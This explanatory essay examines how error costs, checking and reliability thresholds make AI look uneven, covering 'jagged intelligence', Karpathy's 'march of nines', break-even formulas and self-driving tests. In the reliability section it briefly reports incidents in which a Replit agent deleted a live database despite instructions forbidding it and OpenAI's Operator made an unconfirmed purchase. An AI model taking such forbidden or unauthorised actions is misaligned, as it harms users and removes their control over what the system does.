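# Reliability thresholds, error costs and how capable AI appears

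## The claim that error costs make AI look uneven

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, draft letters, summarise documents and write small programs well enough that people use them for these things every day. They look much weaker in work where nearly every action has to be right, such as paying out money. One explanation is that they are worse at this kind of work. Another is that they may be about as good at both kinds, but look bad only where their mistakes have serious consequences.

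Suppose an office uses a system to draft replies to customers and to pay suppliers' invoices, and the system handles 97% of items correctly in both jobs. Out of 10,000 drafts, 300 contain a mistake, but a member of staff reads every letter before it goes out and can fix a bad one in a couple of minutes. Nobody checks the payments, so out of 10,000 invoices, 300 are paid to the wrong account or in the wrong amount. If the average invoice is $500, the office has mishandled $150,000 and still has to find the 300 bad payments. A clerk could check each payment first, but a proper check takes much of the time needed to pay the invoice, so most of the saving would disappear. The office will conclude that the system is good at letters and bad at payments, even though it is equally accurate at both.

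### Success rates, skill and the price of a mistake

The *success rate* is the share of attempts at a task that a system gets right, which is 97% in both of the office's jobs. *Error cost* is the loss that a mistake causes, including what it takes to find and undo it. *Skill* is how well a system does a task, leaving error cost aside. When work is simply right or wrong, the success rate is the natural measure of skill. A letter or a marketing plan can be better or worse without being wrong, so people have to grade its quality. *Apparent capability* is how able a system seems, judging by the work people find it useful for. Error cost affects apparent capability by setting the *required success rate*, above which using a system on a task is worth more than not using it.

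*Reliability* means how dependably a system behaves, which covers more than its success rate: whether it acts consistently, copes with changed conditions, fails in foreseeable ways and does limited harm when it fails. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew these four criteria from engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power and applied them to AI agents, systems that take actions such as editing files or making purchases. They criticise average success rates because very different agents can share one. Suppose two agents each fail on a tenth of their tasks, one always on the same recognisable tenth and the other at random. An office can give the first agent's problem tasks to a person, but it can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail. An average also counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure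 each. The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues cite include an assistant from the software company Replit deleting a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent making a purchase without the user's confirmation.

Error cost depends mostly on the job and reliability mostly on the system, but the possible harm depends on both. For example, an agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it by mistake, however poor its judgement.

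Engineers often express high success rates in nines because percentages are awkward for them. Each *nine* is a tenfold cut in the error rate, so a success rate of *p* has −log₁₀(1 − *p*) nines.

| Nines | Success rate | Errors per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 1,000 |
| Two | 99% | 100 |
| Three | 99.9% | 10 |
| Four | 99.99% | 1 |
| Five | 99.999% | 0.1 (one in 100,000 actions) |

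The office's 97% is about one and a half nines. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but in the payments job it cuts the number of wrong payments from 100 to 10. Reducing the cost of each mistake to a tenth would cut the expected loss by as much as adding a nine.

The best-known statement of the error-cost argument comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that some kinds of work have a very large gap between a demonstration and a product, especially those "where the cost of failure is too high". Karpathy measures progress across that gap in nines of reliability. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and he calls the long work of adding the rest the *march of nines*.

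His software example is useful because it holds the type of work fixed. A bug is a nuisance in "vibe coding", where a person describes a program to an AI and accepts more or less what comes back. But in production code, the software that a company's customers depend on, a bug can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. The same model could therefore look excellent to the hobbyist and unsafe to the company.

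### Where "jaggedness" comes from

AI's unevenness is usually called *jaggedness*, meaning strong performance on some tasks and poor performance on others that look similar or easier. The term goes back to a 2023 experiment with management consultants, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues, 2026; working paper, September 2023). The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level, and randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus an overview of how to write good prompts.

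About half of the consultants, 385 of them, worked on a new shoe for a niche market. They had up to 18 pieces of work to do, from listing ideas and segmenting the market to drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this sort of thing well from simple prompts. Consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the tasks, worked 25.1% faster, and produced answers that human graders scored about 32% higher on average. (Readers may meet a figure of 40% for quality, which Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, gave in the newsletter One Useful Thing.)

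The other 373 consultants used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise the head of an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most room to grow. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer, and the researchers had built the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a good deal of human guidance. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the prompting overview, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is statistically weak. Graders who did not know the correct brand found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong, which made bad answers harder to spot.

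Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between these two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the numbers are out of date. The experiment also had only one task outside the frontier, which the researchers picked because the model would struggle with it, so the result cannot show how common such tasks are. The two halves of the experiment also used different scoring. Graders marked the shoe work from 1 to 10, so one weak idea in a list of ten lowered the score only slightly. The brand question had one right answer, so a consultant who missed the detail in the interviews got no credit. Some of the contrast may therefore come from how heavily each task penalised errors, rather than from how well GPT-4 could do it.

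Karpathy introduced the phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, in a social media post about models that could solve complex mathematics problems but couldn't reliably tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Mollick replied within minutes, pointing to the 2023 paper, and Karpathy answered that he might have come across it. O'Toole (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase.

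Examples of uneven performance go out of date quickly. Metz (2026), in *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate*, describes a Sri Lankan engineer who asked several chatbots whether to walk or drive when taking a car to a repair shop 50 metres away, and was told to walk. Metz also reports that many of the weaknesses people pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 had disappeared by April 2026, and quotes the economist Alex Imas as saying that "the valleys in the technology are closing."

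People are also better at some tasks than others. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, therefore proposes measuring a model's jaggedness against human performance. For each task, the method subtracts the human average from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation, so that 0 means typical human performance. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, both above average, and its index fell to 0.91. Two tasks are far too few to characterise a model, and the paper uses them only to illustrate the method.

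That index doesn't include error costs, so it tries to measure unevenness in skill. Morris and colleagues distinguish this from the jaggedness that users perceive, which can differ because users prompt badly or because the benchmark (a standard set of test questions) leaves out the work they do. Error costs are another reason the two can differ.

### A strong and a weak version

The claim that error costs make AI look uneven can mean two things, and they are easy to run together.

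The strong version of the claim is that skill is roughly even across tasks and error costs produce all of the unevenness in usefulness. The office example, with 97% reliability on both letters and payments, illustrates this version. If it were true in general, AI would look about equally good at everything if mistakes did equally little harm in every task.

In the weak version of the claim, skill is uneven, and error costs enlarge or hide the differences. Different numbers in the office example show both effects. Suppose the system is right 99% of the time on letters and 95% on payments. If mistakes did little harm in either job, the office might use it for both and hardly notice the gap. Because payment mistakes are expensive, the office instead uses it daily for letters and not at all for payments. Now suppose it is right 80% of the time on letters and 99% on payments. The office may still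 find it useful only for letters, even though it is far better at payments. Anyone who judged its skill by how the office used it would wrongly conclude that it was better at letters.

Karpathy does not hold the strong version of the claim, since "jagged intelligence" describes uneven skill, though his remarks about the consequences of failure might suggest otherwise when read alone. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) also combines error costs with uneven skill. Coey argues that an AI's best performance matters when one success is enough, as in a search for a mathematical proof that is easy to verify, and that its worst performance matters when one failure can be catastrophic. People who judge AI by its best work therefore see fast progress, while people who judge it by its worst see slow progress, because every model so far still makes basic mistakes somewhere. This argument concerns how error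 costs shape apparent capability, but it assumes that AI performance has real peaks and troughs.

The economist Joshua Gans formalizes the weak version of the claim in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026). In his account, an AI model has correct answers at scattered points in a space of tasks and has to interpolate between them, so its expected error is small near a point and large in the middle of a wide gap. Using its answer on task *x* is worth 1 − σ²(*x*)/*q*, where σ²(*x*) is the expected squared error and *q* reflects the stakes. A high *q* means that mistakes do little harm or are easy to catch. If the expected squared error is 0.5, the answer is worth 0.5 at *q* = 1, so the user gains by using it. At *q* = 0.25 the same answer is worth −1, and the user does better without it. The AI's skill on the task is the same in both cases, though its skill still varies from task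 to task.

Gans also points out that users meet the gaps in a model's knowledge more than a simple average suggests, which can disappoint them even when average skill is not low and the stakes are not high. The model's knowledge is like a bridge that alternates spans of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the distance on the long ones, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. Gans's companion paper, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, extends the point to organisations, which lose more than a benchmark predicts exactly when the tasks they use AI for most are the ones it handles worst. An office could therefore find AI disappointing even if AI mistakes did it no more harm than they do anyone else.

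Other writers attribute the unevenness mainly to skill itself. In *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay in The Yale Review, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces it to how language models learn and how poorly they generalise. One of her examples is a school arithmetic problem about a boy picking kiwis. Researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse after changes like the addition of an irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. On Mitchell's account, the unevenness would remain even if mistakes had no consequences, which contradicts the strong version of the claim.

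### Driving has moved

For years, driving was the standard example of a domain where AI looked weak. Demonstrations impressed people, but a crash could kill someone, and the cars stayed in trials. In October 2025, Karpathy told Patel that driverless car deployments were still "pretty minimal".

A high error cost does not by itself keep a domain out of AI's reach for good. A serious crash is still about as costly as it ever was, yet driverless taxis now run as a commercial service at scale. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported 15 million rides in 2025, more than triple the year before, and far fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers have. By March 2026 it was providing 500,000 paid rides a week (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*), and by September it had reached 14 American cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands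 driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

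## How reliable a system must be to be worth using

Whether a system is reliable enough to use, in a taxi or an office, depends on the size of the gain from a success and the loss from an error.

Suppose a system gets a task right with probability *p*. A success gains the user *B*, compared with not using the system, and an error loses the user *L*. If nobody checks the results, the average outcome per attempt is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. Using the system pays when *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, and solving for *p* gives the required success rate:

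*p* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

The reliability a system needs depends only on the ratio of *L*, the loss from an error, to *B*, the gain from a success. If the two are equal, the system has to be right more than half the time. If an error loses nine times as much as a success gains, the threshold is 90%, and at 99 times as much it is 99%. When *L* is much larger than *B*, each tenfold increase in the ratio adds about one nine to the threshold, for example raising it from 99% to about 99.9%.

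Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who looked for the probability of disease at which treating and not treating have equal expected value. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that probability as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *H* is the harm of treating a healthy person. This is the formula above with *H* in place of *L*. The rule can also be used to work out from a doctor's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a doctor who treats at a 5% chance of disease considers a missed case 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment.

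An office has a system that is right 97% of the time on both letters and payments. For letters, a good draft saves $20 of staff time, and a bad one wastes $5 because someone has to read it and throw it away. Using the system for drafts therefore breaks even at a success rate of 5/25, or 20%. At 97%, the average draft is worth $19.40 − $0.15 = $19.25, and the office would still save money if three in four drafts were bad.

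Automating an invoice payment saves $2 of a clerk's time. If the invoices are large, a wrong payment might cost $2,000 on average, including money the office never recovers and the hours it spends chasing the rest. The success rate needed to break even is then 2,000/2,002, or 99.9%. At a 97% success rate, the average payment is worth $1.94 − $60 = −$58.06. Over 10,000 items, the office would lose $580,600 on payments, compared with a gain of $192,500 on letters.

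Usefulness can also change abruptly when skill changes only a little. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how often to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. The worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks handed over, so the best share is all or nothing. A small improvement that takes a system past the requirement therefore moves it from getting no work to getting all of it, which could look to an outsider like a sudden leap in ability.

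### What checking does to the requirement

Few offices would let a 97% system pay invoices unchecked. Let a check cost *c* per item and catch a share *d* of the errors. When the clerk catches one, the clerk pays the invoice by hand as before, so the office saves nothing on that item and loses a further *r* on cancelling the bad payment and starting again. Using the system with a check pays when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*] − *c* > 0

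which means that the error rate has to stay below (*B* − *c*) / (*B* + *dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*).

With *c* = $0.50, *d* = 0.99 and *r* = $1, the highest tolerable error rate is 1.5/22.99, or about 6.5%. The required success rate falls from 99.9% to about 93.5%, which the 97% system meets. Out of 10,000 payments, it gets 300 wrong and the clerk catches 297. The office saves $19,400 on the correct payments, then spends $5,000 on checks, $297 on redoing the payments the clerk catches and $6,000 on the three the clerk misses. That leaves $8,103, or about 81 cents a payment.

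Most of this improvement comes from *d*, and 99% is a demanding figure for a person reading through items that are nearly all correct.

| Share of errors the check catches | Required success rate for payments |
|---|---|
| No check | 99.90% |
| 9% | 99.92% |
| 90% | 99.3% |
| 99% | 93.5% |
| 99.9% | 70.0% |

A check that catches only 9% of errors is slightly worse than no check, because it costs more than the few errors it stops would. Industrial safety engineers don't expect people to be much more than 90% reliable. Guidance on control systems from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the chance that an operator fails to act correctly when needed at one in ten for a well-designed system, and at one in a hundred at best, after exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Responding to an alarm is different from reviewing invoices, but these figures suggest that 99%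 is about the most to expect from a human reviewer.

The required success rate also depends on how much checking costs. If a proper check costs $1.50, three-quarters of what the system saves, the requirement goes back up to 97.8% and the 97% system no longer meets it. If the check costs the full $2, then *B* − *c* is zero and no success rate is high enough, because even a perfect system would save the office only what it spent on checking. This is usually the case when the only way to check an answer is to do the task again.

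*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses this to explain why generative AI caught on first in chatbots and image generators, where a person can judge a reply or a picture at a glance, at almost no cost compared with its value. The paper argues that for longer and more complex work, the cost of automating falls while the cost of expert checking does not, until some checks are still possible but no longer worth paying for. It predicts that firms will then deploy systems unchecked more often than they will hold back. By the formula, unchecked use is a mistake only where the success rate is below *L*/(*B* + *L*), as it is for the office's payments but not for its letters. Firms may still make that mistake, because they may not see the loss for some time or may not bear it at all.

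An office only needs to check items for which (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*) is larger than *c*. With the 97% system and a 50-cent check, those are payments where a mistake would cost more than about $18. With a 99.99% system, the threshold is about $5,000. People therefore have good reason to check less as systems improve, but the remaining errors are then more likely to get through.

### What makes an error expensive

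The loss from an error depends on the process around the task as much as on the task itself. If the bank held every payment for a day and staff could cancel the bad ones, a wrong payment might cost $50 instead of $2,000. The required success rate would fall to 96.2%, and the office could use its 97% system without checking each item in advance, even though the system had not improved.

Correcting an error limits the damage only if someone notices it in time. A wrong bank account in a monthly standing order costs one payment if the supplier complains in the first month, and twelve if nobody looks until the end of the year. Aircraft certification treats unnoticed failures as a separate problem for the same reason. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator, the FAA, tells manufacturers to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical, and to shorten the time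 any others can stay hidden. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) apply the idea to AI agents in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They use "recoverability" to mean whether people can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure, and suggest measuring how long detection and repair take as well as how often failures happen.

Loss also grows with the number of people an error affects. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, an engineering textbook page, gives the example of a car with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of killing someone through a technical fault. A country with 1,000 such cars on the road can expect one death in a century, while a country with 10 million can expect 100 deaths a year, although each car is equally safe. A widely used AI model is like the larger fleet, because one flaw in it can affect every customer at once.

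How reliable a system must be also depends on who pays for its errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an incident Pan and colleagues cite, a tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. If the passenger had lost, the error would have cost the airline almost nothing, and by the formula a much less accurate chatbot would have been accurate enough for the airline to use.

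### When a few errors do most of the damage

So far *L* has been an average, which is safe to use when most errors cost roughly the same. Suppose that 999 in 1,000 wrong payments cost $50 each and the other costs $2 million. The average is $2,050, so the required success rate is still about 99.9%. But an office that makes 300 wrong payments has a 74% chance of not making any of the $2 million errors. In that case it would estimate *L* at $50, conclude that it needed a 96.2% success rate, and keep using a system that succeeds 97% of the time and loses money in the long run.

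Pan and colleagues report that AI agents commonly have mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could still get a good average.

Even a correct average can hide something that matters. A firm with $1 million in the bank can survive thousands of $50 mistakes but not one $2 million mistake, however rare. Safety engineers therefore set limits on how often a failure may happen according to how bad it is. The FAA guidance uses these, with frequencies averaged over flight hours:

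| Severity of the failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 hours |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death for a few people other than the crew | 1 in 10 million hours |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion hours |

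The limit of one failure per billion hours comes from dividing up a target for the whole aircraft. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, designers start from one accident per 10 million hours and assume that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could cause one, so each failure is allowed a hundredth of that rate. These rates are per hour, whereas the success rates in this section are per attempt. If an AI agent took 100 actions an hour and any of them could be catastrophic, one catastrophe per billion hours would mean one per 100 billion actions.

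Designers reach such numbers by making sure the aircraft survives the failure of any single component, rather than by perfecting one part. Under the FAA guidance, they have to assume that any component can fail on any flight, whatever its record. The guidance also says that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain. A payments office that followed this approach would cap the size of automatic payments and hold back any payment to a new account, so that no single mistake by the model could cost $2 million.

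Regulators disagree about how much extra weight to give large accidents. TU Delft compares one installation that has a 1 in 100 chance per year of killing one person with another that has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing 100. Both average one death per century, so they are equal under a rule based on average loss. The Dutch reference line for industrial sites gives large accidents extra weight by setting the yearly chance of an accident killing *n* or more people at 10⁻³/*n*², so an accident with ten times the deaths has to be 100 times rarer. For 50 or more deaths, the line is at 1 in 2.5 million per year.

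Britain's figure is far looser. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* calls an accident that kills 50 or more people intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the British one is the outer limit of what is tolerable and sites are expected to do better, but that is unlikely to account for a 500-fold gap. It also objects to relying on cost-benefit tests alone, because they set no upper limit on risk and some consequences are too extreme to accept however unlikely they are. HSE's later *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, partly departed from this, noting that research had cast doubt on giving large accidents extra mathematical weight and making expected loss of life the preferred measure.

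Average loss is therefore a reasonable guide for letters and capped payments. Where one error could ruin the user or kill people, the reliability threshold from the formula is at best a minimum.

### Better than nothing, or better than the clerk?

The formula assigns a value of zero to not using the system. That is correct if the alternative is to leave the task undone or to give it to someone who never makes mistakes. Usually the alternative is a person who makes mistakes, so a system can be worth using according to the formula but worse than the person who does the task now, or the reverse.

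Suppose the office's system improves to 99.8% accuracy on payments, while the clerk is right 99.5% of the time. Unchecked, the system still falls short of the formula's 99.9% requirement and has an average value of −$2.00 per payment. But the clerk falls short too, and the clerk's mistakes cost an average of $10 per payment. The office has to pay its suppliers either way, so switching to the system saves about $8 per invoice even though the system doesn't meet the requirement.

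A system can also exceed the required success rate and still be a worse choice than a person. Suppose a correct translation is worth $100 and a wrong one does $100 of damage, so the required rate is 50%. A system that is right 80% of the time and costs almost nothing yields an average of $60 per document, which makes it well worth using if no translator is available. A translator who is right 95% of the time and charges $20 per document yields $70, so an office that can hire one does better with the translator.

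Huang and colleagues' general rule is that replacing a person with an unchecked AI is worthwhile when the effort saved is worth more than (*B* + *L*) × (*h* − *p*), where *h* is the person's success rate and *B* is the value of the task done correctly. In the translation example, the saving is $20, which is less than $200 × 0.15 = $30, so the translator keeps the job. The higher the stakes, the smaller the accuracy gap a given saving can make up for. But if the system is cheaper and at least as accurate as the person, it gives the better result on average at any stakes. So when errors are expensive in work that somebody has to do anyway, AI has to come close to human accuracy or beat it. Human accuracy may be much lower than the formula's 99.9% or much higher than its 50%.

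Huang and colleagues also apply their model to chest X-rays read by one clinician, counting a case as correct only if all 14 findings matched the experts' labels. The clinician got 44.7% of 38 cases right alone, the AI got 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI's output got 39.5%. Help from the AI cut the time per case from 172.5 to 116.8 seconds. The model implies that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. On these numbers, using the AI is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong reading is worth less than about 18 minutes of the clinician's time, which is hard to believe for a chest X-ray. The evidence is thin, because the drop from 44.7% to 39.5% is two cases out of 38, and the paper uses the example to show how to fit the model to data, not to test it.

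### Where the assumptions break down

The formula takes *p* as known, but users rarely know it for a particular task. Gans builds his model around this problem, since people see a system's average quality but have to decide whether to use it for one job. Suppose the 97% on payments combines 99.95% on routine invoices, which make up four-fifths of the total, with about 85% on unusual ones. An office that sees only the average should not use the system unchecked, but one that can tell the two kinds of invoice apart can let the system pay the routine ones unchecked, gaining about $1 on each, and give the rest to the clerk. A model that could estimate its chance of being right could do this sorting by declining to answer when its confidence is too low. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes scoring models with penalties set by the same break-even rule.

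Overestimating or underestimating *p* causes harm. In Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overrate the AI hand too much work to it and the quality of their work falls, while workers who underrate it do more by hand and miss some of the gains. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence about reliability may no longer hold once someone changes the model, its instructions or the tools it uses.

Errors may also be more common where they cost more. The formula multiplies an average error rate by an average loss, so it understates the damage if the unusual invoices are also the largest.

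Errors that occur together can greatly increase the risk of ruin, even though they have little effect on the average cost, since 300 wrong payments cost the same total whether they come one at a time or all at once. If a supplier changes its invoice format and the system misreads every copy, the whole year's errors may occur in one afternoon.

When one system checks another, their errors must also be independent. If two systems each err on 3% of payments and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.09%, which would just meet the 99.9% requirement. If they share half of their errors, both are wrong on 1.5%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, and conclude that nobody should multiply such success rates without evidence of independence. Under the FAA's stricter guidance, any set of failures counts as a single failure unless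 the manufacturer can show that they are independent.

In almost any organisation, the person using the system bears only part of the loss from its errors. Suppose a clerk saves $2 of effort by letting the system pay an invoice unchecked, and suffers the equivalent of $20 in blame when it goes wrong. The clerk benefits from skipping the check if the system is right more than 20/22, or 91%, of the time. At 97%, the clerk gains $1.34 per payment on average while the employer loses $58. Huang and colleagues show that this can happen even when workers are perfectly rational and know exactly how good the AI is. A better AI can even make things worse for the employer, because people who are poor at spotting its errors may stop doing the work themselves. One remedy Huang and colleagues analyse is to reward workers for checking, where the employer can observe it.

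The loss may also fall on people outside the organisation, who had no say in the decision. Safety regulators set stricter limits for risks to these people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) puts the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 per year for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them. A company that counts only its own losses will set its required success rate too low for everyone else.

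## The march of nines: why a working demonstration is far from a product

An office that needs to raise the share of payments its system gets right from 97% to 99.9% has to estimate how long the improvement will take. Counted in nines, the work is about half done, because 97% is about one and a half nines and 99.9% is three, although it looks almost finished in percentages.

### Karpathy's argument

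Karpathy's case for counting in nines comes from self-driving cars. When Patel asked in October 2025 why self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy answered that it had taken much longer and was still unfinished. Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014 Karpathy rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, which drove perfectly, and he thought the product was very close. After his years at Tesla, he says there are still more nines to go, and the experience has left him "very unimpressed by demos".

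His argument runs as follows:

1. A demonstration shows a system that works about 90% of the time, which is one nine.
2. Each further nine takes about the same amount of work.
3. Where failure is very costly, a product needs many nines.
4. In those fields, therefore, the product comes long after the demonstration.

The 90% figure is a round number and may be too high. If a system fails half the time, a company that films five attempts still has a 97% chance of getting at least one clean run. Karpathy trusts prepared demonstrations least and those he can interact with slightly more, but in both cases the product still has to cope with situations that the demonstration left out. If a demonstration shows less than 90% reliability, the product has further to go, which strengthens the conclusion.

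Karpathy estimates the pace of progress from memory. He says that in about five years at Tesla, the team went through "maybe three nines or two nines", which works out at 20 to 30 months per nine. He doesn't say whether he is counting errors per mile, per trip or per decision. The unit makes little difference to the pace, since a tenfold cut in errors per trip is also about a tenfold cut per mile, but it does matter when comparing systems. A car that makes one serious error in 1,000 ten-mile trips has three nines per trip but four per mile.

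At Tesla's pace, the office would wait between two and a half and nearly four years before it could leave payments unchecked.

### Does each nine take the same work?

Karpathy told Patel that "every single nine is the same amount of work," but people often retell the argument as if each nine took exponentially more work than the last. The confusion is understandable because the same work adds fewer percentage points each time. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9. If the work per nine is constant, the work per percentage point rises tenfold with each nine.

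In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) gets this right and applies it to AI agents that write code. He describes a common mistake in which people spend some years making a technology 90% reliable, then expect the last 10% to take a tenth as long. If the first nine took two years, they expect to finish in about ten weeks. On the equal-work premise, they need two more years to reach 99% and another two to reach 99.9%. Gorman's example is a more or less working web browser built by agents, which people took as a sign that agents would soon build browsers that really work. He bases the premise on the experience of people who have worked on high-integrity software, so, like Karpathy's recollection, it is a practitioner's judgement and not a measurement.

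Whether the premise is plausible depends on what the remaining errors are like. Suppose first that each round of engineering removes half of them. Cutting errors tenfold then takes 3.3 rounds, whether the system starts at 90% or 99.99% reliability, which is Karpathy's premise in mathematical form. On a logarithmic chart, the error rate falls in a straight line.

Now suppose the system makes many separate kinds of error, some common and most rare. The most common kind spoils one attempt in 10, and the *i*th most common spoils 1/*i*² as many, so the second spoils one in 40 and the tenth one in 1,000. Before any fixes, the system fails on 16.4% of attempts. If engineers always fix the most common remaining kind, the error rate after *k* fixes is about 0.1/*k*. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore takes ten times as many fixes.

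| Success rate | Work so far, if each unit of work cuts errors tenfold | Fixes so far, if failures fall off as 1/*i*² | How often the last kind fixed used to occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 unit | 1 | 1 in 10 attempts |
| 99% | 2 units | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 3 units | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99.99% | 4 units | 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

As the last column shows, engineers also cannot fix a failure until they know about it. If they fixed each kind the first time it came up, the error rate would fall only inversely with the square root of the number of attempts, so each nine would take 100 times as many attempts as the one before.

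The square in 1/*i*² keeps the arithmetic simple. With 1/*i*³, each nine would need about three times as many fixes as the last, and with 1/*i*^1.5 it would need 100 times as many. If each kind of failure were half as common as the one before, every fix would halve the remaining errors, and the work per nine would be constant again. So the equal-work premise is safe when rare failures add up to very little, but doubtful when they form a long tail.

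Driving seems to have such a tail. Karpathy mentions "all these different pockets of behavior that need patching" once a product is used in the real world. For the work per nine to stay constant in the 1/*i*² case, each fix has to cover ten times as many kinds of failure as a fix did one nine earlier. Programmers can't do that by writing a separate rule for every odd situation. Retraining a neural network might work, because one training run can include examples of thousands of rare situations, and a network that has seen fallen trees and spilled cargo may also stop for a sofa in the road.

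Better tools could have the same effect by letting a team make ten times as many fixes in the same time. Two or three unmeasured nines are too little evidence to tell whether each nine took Tesla's team the same amount of work, or whether each required more fixes than the last and the team got faster at making them.

### Proving that a system is reliable

Even if each nine takes the same engineering, the testing needed to confirm it grows tenfold. If a system errs on a share *e* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without an error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below *e*, a tester needs a clean run so long that a system with error rate *e* would manage it only 5% of the time:

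(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *e*) ≈ 3/*e*

The approximation holds because ln 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is very close to −*e*.

| Success rate to be shown | Error-free attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |
| 99.999% | 299,572 |

By the same formula, one flawless demonstration shows only that the success rate is probably above 5%. Ten in a row raise that lower bound to 74%.

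To show that the system gets 99.9% of payments right, the office has to check about 3,000 of them and find no errors. If it finds one error, it needs to check about 4,700 payments in total to support the same conclusion. A system that is right 99.99% of the time makes a tenth of the errors the office allows, yet it has about a one in four chance of making at least one error in 2,995 payments and failing the zero-error test. The sample also has to resemble the real work, because checking 3,000 routine invoices doesn't show how the system handles unusual ones.

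These numbers are manageable for an office but not for a carmaker that wants to show its cars rarely kill anyone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, used the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A car that matches this rate completes a given mile without a death 99.9999989% of the time, or nearly eight nines. Dividing 3 by the rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover it.

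Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive if some failures did occur, first to measure the failure rate to within 20%, and then to show that it was 20% lower than the human rate. The figures in years all assume the same fleet of 100 cars.

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures during the test | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
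| The failure rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

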